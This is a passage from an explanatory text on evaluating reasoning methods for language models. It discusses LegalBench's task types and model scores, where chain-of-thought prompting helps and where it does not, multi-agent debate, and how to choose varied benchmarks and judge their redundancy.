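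Small models still have plenty of room to improve on StrategyQA. Yu and colleagues tested two that reason by passing text repeatedly through the same layers. Ouro-1.4B scored 64.0%, and Huginn-0125 scored 54.0%, about what a program that always answered no would get.

### Legal reasoning in four steps

LegalBench grew out of a public call for tasks in August 2022. Guha and colleagues, who include many lawyers and legal scholars, assembled its 162 tasks from 36 sources. These sources were existing datasets, unreleased data that scholars had labelled for earlier research, and new datasets. Every task has at least 50 questions, and the average is 563, for a total of about 91,000.

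American law students learn to analyse a case in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Guha and colleagues illustrate these steps with a case in which Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in federal court under diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, runs a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. To determine which states BusinessMart is a citizen of, the court has to decide where it has its "principal place of business".

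- **Issue.** The legal question is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The example states it outright, but in practice a lawyer may have to find the question in the facts.
- **Rule.** In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place from which a company's senior officers direct and control its activities.
- **Application.** The chief executive and the board are senior officers in this sense, and they work in California.
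- **Conclusion.** BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

The sales in Texas and the factory in Florida don't matter, but a solver has to recall the rule to know that. Someone who didn't know *Hertz* might reasonably choose Texas.

### Six types of task

LegalBench tests each of the four steps in separate tasks. It also tests two skills that do not fit neatly into those steps: interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. The counts below come from the paper's itemised list of tasks. The paper's summary gives slightly different counts, which do not add up to 162 tasks.

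| Type of reasoning | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decide whether some facts raise a particular legal question |
| Rule-recall | 5 | State a legal rule, or answer a question about what the law is |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Give the legal outcome of some facts under a rule |
| Rule-application | the same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome |
| Interpretation | 118 | Classify a legal text or answer a question about it |
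| Rhetorical-understanding | 10 | Identify what a passage of legal argument does |

One issue-spotting task uses posts from an online legal advice forum. In one post, a person on social services asks why they have been asked by the office for a year of bank information. The model only has to say whether the post concerns public benefits, which it does, and not whether the office may ask for this information.

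In one rule-conclusion task, the model must decide which body of law governs a contract. The prompt includes the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of laws on commerce, covers sales of movable goods, while common law covers real estate and services. In one example, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. A bike is a movable good, so the answer is the Uniform Commercial Code.

In one LegalBench interpretation task, the model must determine whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other. One example clause lets a company access an information system at any time and retrieve all its files. The correct answer is yes, although the clause never uses the word "audit".

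Rule-application uses the same questions as rule-conclusion but grades the explanation. A person with legal training judges whether it contains errors and whether it contains any analysis. "The Uniform Commercial Code governs because it covers goods" has no errors but fails on analysis because it omits the step that a bike is a good. This comes closer to grading reasoning than anything in the other three benchmarks, but it is slow and expensive. Guha and colleagues did it for only three models, and for six of the twelve tasks they graded a sample of 30 answers each.

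Reading the explanations showed that some correct answers came with wrong reasons. In one question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court cannot hear the case because diversity jurisdiction requires a claim above $75,000. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer and mentioned the amount, but its explanation also included the claim that the parties failed the citizenship test because they came from different states, when the test requires them to be from different states.

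Six of the twelve tasks concern this rule. The hardest involves two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, so the model has to add up amounts and compare them with the threshold. A method that improved only arithmetic could therefore raise scores on these tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a mathematical method transfers to law should report the six separately.

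### Yes/no answers and contracts

Most LegalBench tasks have simple answers. There are 112 binary tasks, 35 multiple-choice tasks, 8 in which the model assigns one or more labels from a longer list, and 7 in which it writes free text. StrategyQA is entirely yes/no, so the two benchmarks are more similar in answer type than their subjects suggest. A method that only made a model less likely to answer yes could change the scores on both.

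LegalBench covers a narrower range of subjects than its name implies. Interpretation tasks make up 118 of its 162 tasks (73%), and 86 of those 118 come from just three collections of contracts. One collection, CUAD, supplied 38 tasks. CUAD originally tested whether models could find relevant passages in long contracts, and Guha and colleagues turned this into yes/no questions about single clauses. Another 34 tasks concern merger agreements. A plain average over all 162 tasks therefore mostly measures how well a model reads contracts.

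Other types depend on even fewer sources. Sixteen of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from the same forum. LegalBench has one task on the law of evidence, which is to decide whether a statement is hearsay. The benchmark is in English and mostly concerns American civil law, so a gain on it is weak evidence that a method works for criminal law or for the law of another country.

### How models have ranked

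Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023, so the scores below do not describe current models. They still show how much a ranking can depend on the type of reasoning. Most tasks are scored by balanced accuracy, which stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the more common answer.

| Type of reasoning (2023 scores) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | Flan-T5-XXL | WizardLM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
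| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 | 24.1 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 59.8 |

GPT-4 scored highest in every category, but second place went to three different models. Claude-1 nearly matched GPT-4 at recalling rules. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with only 11 billion parameters, beat both GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 at spotting issues and understanding arguments, but did much worse than either on rules and conclusions. A few models often produced output that the scoring program could not use, so some low scores had little to do with legal ability.

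Scores also varied within a type of task. When recognising the legal topic of forum posts, GPT-4 scored above 95% on posts about immigration, traffic or estates, but only 70.6% on posts about torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

Current models score higher and closer together. On October 13, 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first of 151 models with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The top 50 models all scored between 83.7% and 88.6%, while GPT-3.5, which was still listed, scored 64.4%. The table did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models.

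Vals AI also ran some models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Thinking raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 66.0% to 76.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80.0% to 82.5%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 83.0% to 82.1%.

A difference of a point or two between scores from separate tests should not count for much. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) reports LegalBench scores for ten large models, five of which also appear under the same name in the Vals AI table. All five scored between 1 and 4 points lower in *Thomson*. The order also changed, with GPT-5.4 2 points ahead of GLM-5.2 at Vals AI but slightly behind it in *Thomson*. A published score is a poor baseline because it could be off by more than a method's whole gain.

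### What LegalBench leaves out

LegalBench tasks use single clauses, short passages or brief sets of facts because most models could process only a few pages at a time when the project began. The tasks usually don't test whether a model can find the relevant clause in a long document, which lawyers have to do first.

LegalBench also includes only questions with objectively correct answers, whereas lawyers spend much of their time on questions where informed people disagree. Some of its answers are still debatable. Vals AI gives the example of a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered "primarily" Rule 5, which covers later papers, and mentioned Rule 4 as an additional source. It scored zero, although the question doesn't specify the kind of notice.

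LegalBench tests the steps of legal reasoning separately. In the BusinessMart case, a lawyer who recalled the wrong rule would apply the wrong test and probably name the wrong state. In most LegalBench tasks, an early mistake cannot affect later steps in this way, because the prompt supplies the result of the previous step. A method that helps a model keep a long argument consistent might therefore show no gain on LegalBench.

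The same models score much lower on tests of longer legal work. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), that model scores 88.51% on LegalBench, 55.29% on a benchmark of legal research and 6.67% on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) has models complete legal work using documents, spreadsheets and file tools. Gemini 4 Argon led that test in October 2026 with a pass rate of 27.08%, taking about 29 minutes per task, compared with about 13 seconds per LegalBench question.

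Training can also affect scores on the two kinds of test very differently. Chen and colleagues further trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B, with an emphasis on legal, tax and journalistic work. Its score rose from 78.8% to 82.3% on LegalBench and from 70.6% to 85.7% on Harvey's benchmark. Their scoring must be far more lenient than Vals AI's, so only the change is informative. Among the five small models they tested, Gemma 4 31B had the highest score on LegalBench, 83.1%, and the lowest on Harvey's benchmark, 34.2%.

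## Where step-by-step prompting helps and where it does not

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-studied example of a method that helps more on some kinds of task than on others. It only requires a change to the prompt, so researchers have tried it on hundreds of datasets. It brings large gains in mathematics but usually little gain on commonsense questions, and results in law vary.

### Early results in mathematics

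Even in mathematics, writing out steps did not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 both to answer MATH problems directly and to write full solutions. It got 6.9% of the test problems right when it gave only the answer and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. The researchers suspected that one wrong step led to more errors in the text after it. The models were also poor at using correct steps. A smaller GPT-2 that received the whole reference solution except the final answer still got only about 40% of the problems right.

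On GSM8K that same year, by contrast, written solutions raised accuracy from 5.2% to 20.6%. Cobbe and colleagues used a model four times larger than GPT-2, with a calculator and easier steps, so fewer early mistakes would have spoiled its later steps. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly expected written solutions to help once models became more reliable. In tests by Sprague and colleagues in 2024, GPT-4o Mini solved 24.3% of MATH problems when it answered directly and 69.6% when it wrote out steps.

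### What published comparisons show

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. Together these papers made 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The researchers sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without looking at the results. If a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best one. They left out methods that call the model several times or give it tools.

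Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. In the other categories, models averaged 56.8% with it and 56.1% without it. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference as a success, because writing out steps takes more computation and direct answering might do as well with the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

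A few datasets outside those three categories also showed large gains, and many of them involve similar reasoning. In one task, the model has to count steps to work out where a series of moves ends. Another, on moral scenarios, contains two separate questions and requires a combined answer.

One of the exceptions is a set of legal questions about arguments in civil procedure. Sprague and colleagues attribute this exception to the substantial reasoning the task requires. Their explanation is weak, because the US law school admission test questions they ran themselves also require reasoning and showed little or no gain.

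### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets with both kinds of prompt. The direct prompt told the model to answer immediately, and they checked that the answer came near the start of the completion. The table gives the 14 models' average accuracy on six of the datasets when the prompts had no worked examples. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Each figure is rounded separately.

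| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.1% | 84.4% | +52.2 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 12.9% | 43.5% | +30.6 |
| MATH | 21.7% | 49.3% | +27.6 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 |
| MMLU | 71.6% | 74.8% | +3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.9% | −1.3 |

The largest gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 67.2 points, for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K. On MATH, the largest gain was 45.3 points, for GPT-4o Mini. (The paper's text gives lower maximums of 66.9 and 41.6 points, which its results table shows for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.) On CommonsenseQA, 9 of the 14 models did worse with the method. Across all five commonsense datasets, average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.7%.

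Step-by-step prompting had an intermediate benefit on tasks that combine ordinary language with strict rules. MuSR includes short murder mysteries in which the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. GPT-4o's accuracy on these mysteries rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with step-by-step prompting.

Step-by-step prompting produced almost no gain on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that Sprague and colleagues class as mathematical, but this is probably not a real exception. Each question has four answer choices, and the models scored close to 25% with either prompt, so they may have been guessing. If the questions were far too hard for the models with either prompt, the method could not have shown a gain.

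The exact prompt mattered little. Llama 3.1 8B had similar average scores with four common wordings of the chain-of-thought instruction. Adding worked examples changed the size of some gains, but scores generally improved on the same datasets.

### Why StrategyQA is an exception

Step-by-step prompting helped little on most commonsense datasets, but 10 of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Sprague and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Geva and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that a solver has to break into steps. Once the solver has found those steps, carrying them out is easy, which would explain why the gain is much smaller than on GSM8K.

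Another possible reason is that writing out steps helps a model retrieve facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found some evidence of this in science. They extracted individual facts from the output of models with extra training in reasoning, then added those facts to the prompts of the original models. The original models then did better, even when they already contained the facts. The reasoning had apparently brought up knowledge that the original models contained but had not used.

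Some of the StrategyQA gain also seems to come from how answers were extracted. Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 66.4% with direct answers to 73.7% with step-by-step answers, but the extractor could not parse 11.7% of the direct answers, compared with 0.3% of the step-by-step ones. If unparsed answers scored zero, Gemma's accuracy on the direct answers that could be parsed was about 75%, so its reasoning may not have improved at all.

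Step-by-step prompting raised Mistral 7B's score by 10.3 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. With six examples, the model scored 72.0% when it answered directly and 70.7% when it worked in steps. The examples raised its direct score by 16 points, so the baseline without them was probably too low. Llama 2 7B gained 8 points from step-by-step prompting, but this means little because it scored below 40% with either prompt, worse than a coin toss.

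Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the StrategyQA scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash by 1 to 3 points. An evaluator who tested only these three models would conclude that it harms commonsense reasoning, but could easily conclude that it helps after testing only weak models.

### Equals signs in MMLU

Step-by-step prompting produced a small average gain on MMLU, but MMLU's subjects range from law to mathematics, so the gain could still be large on a few of them. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's written steps.

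Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's overall MMLU score by 4.2 points. The 10.3% of questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 of those points, so the gain was about 23 points on those questions and 2 on the rest. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, questions with an equals sign contributed 17.1 of GPT-4o's 17.7 points gained.

According to the paper's summary, such questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, but that is close to the top of the range across the 14 models. The median share is about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU Pro. For Llama 2 7B, a weak model, the share is only 10% on MMLU.

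Whether an equals sign appears in a model's steps also depends on how the model approached the question, so the same question may fall into different groups for different models. The sign is therefore more useful for explaining a gain afterwards than for predicting which questions will benefit.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why step-by-step prompting helps with mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning turns the story into an instruction to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution does the division to get 40.

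Each model wrote its plan as a short Python program, then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In another setting, a Python interpreter ran the program instead. The table compares these settings with ordinary direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, all with worked examples in the prompt.

| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K-Hard |
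|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then steps | 78.7% | 32.4% | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Chain of thought | 86.4% | 32.4% | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then Python | 80.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 70.4% |

A plan alone did not help Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Its plans must have been mostly sound, since Python got the right answer from about 80% of them. The model couldn't do several calculations without writing down the intermediate results, but when it could write them down, it did about as well as Python.

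On GSM8K-Hard, the numbers were too large for the models to calculate reliably even when they worked step by step, and Python did much better. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can be applied to any kind of problem but is a poor substitute for a proper solver. The results on ordinary GSM8K don't really support calling it a poor substitute, because it beat Python there for both models.

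The evidence is weaker for logic. On FOLIO, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a short text, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 54% and 60% in all five settings. Its plans for the logic solver often contained errors, and 28.6% of the plans would not run.

If the gain comes mainly from execution, chain-of-thought prompting should help more with the LegalBench tasks that involve adding up claims than with deciding whether a contract clause grants a right to audit.

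### Multiple-choice answers and contamination

Most of the non-mathematical datasets that Sprague and colleagues used are multiple choice. Step-by-step prompting might help more when a model has to produce its own answer, so they included two datasets with other answer types. MuSiQue requires short answers that combine several facts, and average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with step-by-step prompting. BiGGen Bench requires longer responses, which another model grades from 1 to 5. The share of responses that scored at least 4 rose by less than 1 percentage point on average.

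That average includes both a gain of 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a loss of 24 for Qwen 2 7B. The comparison is also less clear than the others, because a long response can contain reasoning regardless of the prompt. The multiple-choice objection therefore has only a partial answer.

Contamination is harder to rule out, and Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address it directly. Memorized final answers would raise the score for direct answering, while memorized solutions would raise the score for step-by-step prompting, so contamination could make the benefit of steps look smaller or larger than it is. The 30.6-point gain on GSM8K-Hard is reassuring because that dataset uses larger numbers than GSM8K, which changes the answers.

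### Models trained to reason at length

The most serious limitation is the age of the models. Sprague and colleagues tested models that wrote out steps when a prompt asked for them. Developers now train models to reason at length without being asked, and users can often limit this reasoning or switch it off. Sprague and colleagues suggested that training models to reason this way might extend the benefit to more kinds of task.

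Li and colleagues came closest to repeating the original test. They combined ten science benchmarks and compared low with high reasoning effort in leading models. They then split the questions into 8,527 that contained a number and 4,757 that didn't. High effort helped more on the questions with numbers, as the earlier results would suggest.

They also collected the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with low effort and right with high effort. Of these 1,260 questions, 93% contained a number, compared with 64% of all the questions they had sorted. The overall gains from longer reasoning were modest, at 3.0 points for GPT-5 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these gains are relative to short reasoning, so they do not show how much the models would lose with no reasoning at all.

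*DynamicMind* (2025) compares fast, normal and slow modes of answering. It similarly finds that the fast mode is reasonably accurate on commonsense questions but performs poorly on complex mathematics.

Thinking often produces small gains on legal tasks. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 3.5 points higher than the ordinary version on one set of tasks and 4.1 higher on another. The best models were still about 28 points ahead on the first set. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tests whether models can follow the *Bluebook*, the standard guide to American legal citation. Moderate thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 42.2% to 47.5%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which has models judge answers to legal questions in Chinese, reports that thinking usually helps.

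The effect can be much larger when the task is to apply a set of rules. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) tests models on decisions under company policies. In one setting, reasoning added 21.8 points (interval 16.1 to 27.8). This result conflicts with a simple division between mathematics and everything else, but it may still fit the execution explanation, since applying a policy can mean checking several conditions and remembering which ones the case meets.

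More reasoning can also make legal answers much worse. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on which version of a law applies to past events. Thinking lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 29.2% to 2.0%, but high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's from 2.1% to 23.7%. The paper attributes many of the errors to a default preference for the newer law.

A further test supports that explanation. Without a hint, Qwen3-80B scored 2.8% with thinking and 8.0% without thinking. When the researchers added to the prompt a short account of when new laws apply to earlier events, the score rose to 51.2% with thinking and fell to 6.6% without thinking. The model could already reason about the cases, but this didn't help while it started from the wrong rule.

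The starting assumption may also matter more than the amount of reasoning when a model judges whether a source is reliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) finds that four models gave sources with spurious figures about as much credit as sources with plausible methods, with thinking on or off.

Longer reasoning is not a sign of a better answer. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), models comparing legal cases used more computation on answers they got wrong than on those they got right. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because models probably reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong.

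Thinking can help with difficult non-mathematical judgements too. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models judged which of two responses was better, with and without thinking. On ordinary chat, they were right both ways on 93.4% of examples, so there was little room for improvement. On difficult chat, they were right only with thinking on 22.5% of examples. Some apparent differences between task families may therefore be differences in difficulty.

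Many of these comparisons probably understate the effect of reasoning, because models sometimes still reason when thinking is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B sometimes left its thinking section empty but still wrote phrases such as "wait" in its answer as it reconsidered. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 such phrases in the model's MATH-500 answers with thinking off, and none in the answers of an older model without a thinking mode.

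Numerical questions still seem to benefit most from extra reasoning, but the newer results contradict the stronger claim that other tasks gain almost nothing. None of the legal studies tested the same models on mathematics under the same conditions, so their gains can't be compared directly with those on GSM8K.

### Debate and self-correction

The benefit of other methods that leave the model unchanged also depends on the task. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of debate with four models on nine benchmarks.

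None of the five methods significantly beat chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. They did better in mathematics than overall. The table gives GPT-4o Mini's results for the original version of debate and for self-consistency, which takes a vote without discussion.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
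| GSM8K | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| MATH | 71.7% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| MMLU | 65.3% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% |

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K and 2.5 higher on MATH, but 2.1 lower on CommonsenseQA and 6.0 lower on MMLU. (The paper's text says this version lost on all nine benchmarks, but its table contradicts this.) *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also reports that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. This is plausibly because a model can check another's arithmetic more easily than it can refute a persuasive but wrong argument about everyday life.

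The gains from debate may not come from the discussion itself. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with self-correction, in which each copy revises its answer without seeing the others' answers. Both did much better than a single attempt on a difficult set of MMLU questions, but self-correction matched or beat debate for all three models.

Debate looked more successful in earlier work partly because researchers often compared it with a plain prompt. The five versions of debate beat that baseline in 34 of 45 comparisons on GPT-4o Mini.

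The baseline matters just as much for chain-of-thought prompting. For GPT-4o Mini on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.5 points, while Sprague and colleagues measured 62.3. Zhang and colleagues' baseline prompt contained only the problem, and the model probably wrote out steps without being told to. Sprague and colleagues' baseline prompt told it to answer immediately. The 62.3 points measure how much writing out steps improves accuracy, while the 2.5 points are closer to what a user would gain by adding "Let's think step by step".

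## Choosing benchmarks that differ enough

The choice of benchmarks determines which failures an evaluation can detect. Sprague and colleagues found the limits of chain-of-thought prompting because they tested it on datasets that involve little calculation as well as on mathematics. If they had tested it only on mathematics, it would have looked like a general improvement.

### Starting from the claim

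Liang and colleagues listed the kinds of task they wanted to cover before they picked any datasets, then chose a subset for coverage, usefulness and feasibility. Working in this order shows what is missing, which is hard to see in a collection assembled from whatever datasets already exist. The same approach works for a reasoning method:

1. Write down the claim. An example is "Listing the relevant facts before answering makes small models more accurate on any question that takes several steps."
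2. Write down the most plausible narrower explanation. Here, the list may only help the model recall facts.
3. List the ways in which tasks can differ.
4. Pick benchmarks that differ in several of these ways at once, including one where the narrower explanation predicts no gain. GSM8K would do here, because its problems state nearly all the facts.
5. Record the choice, and what it leaves out, before running the method.

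For most methods, the differences that matter between tasks are the knowledge they need, whether the question makes the steps clear, the answer type, the length, and whether the reasoning is formal or interpretive. In formal reasoning, fixed rules settle the answer, while interpretive reasoning requires the solver to judge what some words cover.

| | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
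| Knowledge | A little everyday knowledge | School mathematics and competition techniques | Facts from many subjects | Legal terms, and rules if the prompt omits them |
| Steps | Mostly follow from the story | Solver must find them | Solver must find them | Instructions usually set them |
| Reasoning | Formal | Formal | Mostly comparing facts | Mostly interpretive |
| Answer type | Number | Number or expression | Yes or no | Mostly yes/no or another label |
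| Text | A few sentences | Usually a few sentences | Under ten words on average | A clause or short passage |

In the table, the answers to both mathematics benchmarks are numbers or expressions, while the answers to the other two are mostly yes or no. This is a weakness in the set, because if a method helps on the first two and fails on the others, either the subject or the answer type could be the reason.

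Psychologists avoid this problem with a crossed design, measuring every trait with every testing method. Desai and colleagues adapted the idea to benchmarks. An evaluator can do a small version by turning a few hundred GSM8K problems into yes/no questions, such as "Did each person eat 6 cookies?", with a wrong number in half of them. MuSiQue, which has short free-text answers, can supply the opposite case. If the gain disappears on the yes/no version of GSM8K, the answer type is probably responsible.

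In the study by Desai and colleagues, benchmarks graded by a language model stood apart from the others, but multiple-choice benchmarks and those that match a free response to a reference answer did not form clearly separate groups. Including one task with open-ended answers may therefore add more variety than switching between numeric answers and labels.

### Three families or four

Recent classifications put both GSM8K and MATH under mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to generate questions for more than 100 tasks, and separates mathematics (algebra, arithmetic and geometry) from both "algorithmic thinking" (search, optimization and procedures) and logic. *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "symbolic" for deduction, proof and working out rules from examples. It lists GSM8K under basic mathematics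 and StrategyQA under knowledge reasoning, which suits StrategyQA better than "commonsense".

A classification of reasoning may not be usable as a list of task families. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine kinds of reasoning. It separates mathematics, commonsense and code, but it also includes chain-of-thought reasoning and reasoning with retrieved documents, which are closer to methods than to tasks.

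GSM8K and MATH seem to measure somewhat different things. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the component common to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In what remained of the scores, GSM8K correlated with a coding benchmark (0.53) and MATH with the hard science questions in GPQA (0.59).

This is weak evidence because the second correlation was unstable. It was 0.92 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among those released in the next six months. The negative correlations between the two groups, which Krakauer treats as a sign of real trade-offs, could also arise without any. Removing a shared component forces the remainders to roughly cancel out, so the leftover correlations among five benchmarks will average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

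The other finding is more relevant here because it concerns a method. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated mathematics tasks. Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 9.7 on MATH, while Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.5 and 1.1. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples and the MATH prompts had none, so some of Qwen's gain on MATH may come from learning how to present an answer. Even so, a gain on one of these benchmarks doesn't guarantee a similar gain on the other.

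The four benchmarks are best described as covering three families, with mathematics tested at two levels of difficulty. Someone who can run only four benchmarks and wants four families should drop GSM8K or MATH, whichever leaves the model less room to improve. Word sorting or coin tracking would serve as the "algorithmic" benchmark, and a set of deduction problems as the "symbolic" one.

Other additions would test things that all four benchmarks mostly miss:

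- **Code** requires a long answer in which every part has to work, and running the program checks it.
- **Planning** requires a series of decisions in which an early mistake limits the later options.
- **Long documents** make the model find the relevant passage before it can reason about it.
- **Open-ended writing** has no single correct answer, so it shows whether a method depends on having one. Its scores also depend on the grader's preferences.

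The best benchmark to add depends on how the method works. For a voting scheme, it is one with open-ended answers, and for a prompt that makes a model restate the question, it is one with long documents.

### Why similar benchmarks add little evidence

Suppose a method improves results on one arithmetic benchmark, and it seems equally likely that the method is general or that it only helps with arithmetic. A gain on a second arithmetic benchmark leaves those odds at 1 to 1, because we would expect it either way. If the method also improves results on a legal benchmark, where a general method would have a 90% chance of doing so and an arithmetic-only method 10%, the odds become 9 to 1 that it is general.

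If a method's gains on *n* benchmarks have a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is roughly as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) uncorrelated benchmarks. Four benchmarks therefore count as 2.5 when the correlation is 0.2, but only 1.1 when it is 0.9.

Published correlations are high, but they compare models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's analysis notes swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

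Several studies conclude that one general ability explains most of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer's figure was 90% for five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, and its largest component accounted for only about half of the variation.

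Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything, which makes any two benchmarks look similar. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share explained by the general factor fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

Even a very strong general factor would not show that a method's gain on one task carries over to others. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores correlate across benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, a method that improves one ability would leave the others unchanged.

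Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data. This component separates models that do well on tasks such as operating a computer, but worse on vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The five models at one end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

Some evidence also suggests that training can move abilities in opposite directions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found a strong general factor that rose with model size. They also estimated that training to follow instructions had an effect of +1.82 on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark and −1.03 on the ability specific to MuSR, which includes the murder mysteries. The estimate for MuSR was much less stable, and the models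 differed in many other ways, so the training may not have caused the loss.

Sprague and colleagues ran the same models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and the method's large gain on GSM8K did not carry over to CommonsenseQA. To check whether two benchmarks are redundant, an evaluator should run a few familiar methods on a small sample from each and compare the gains. If the gains nearly always rise and fall together, one of the two benchmarks is enough.

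### When a benchmark has become too easy

A model that scores 97% on GSM8K can gain at most 3 points, so a method that corrects half of its mistakes will add 1.5 points. If the model scored 70%, the same method would add 15. A method that adds 1.5 points on GSM8K and 6 on LegalBench may look better suited to law than to arithmetic when the only difference is the room for improvement.

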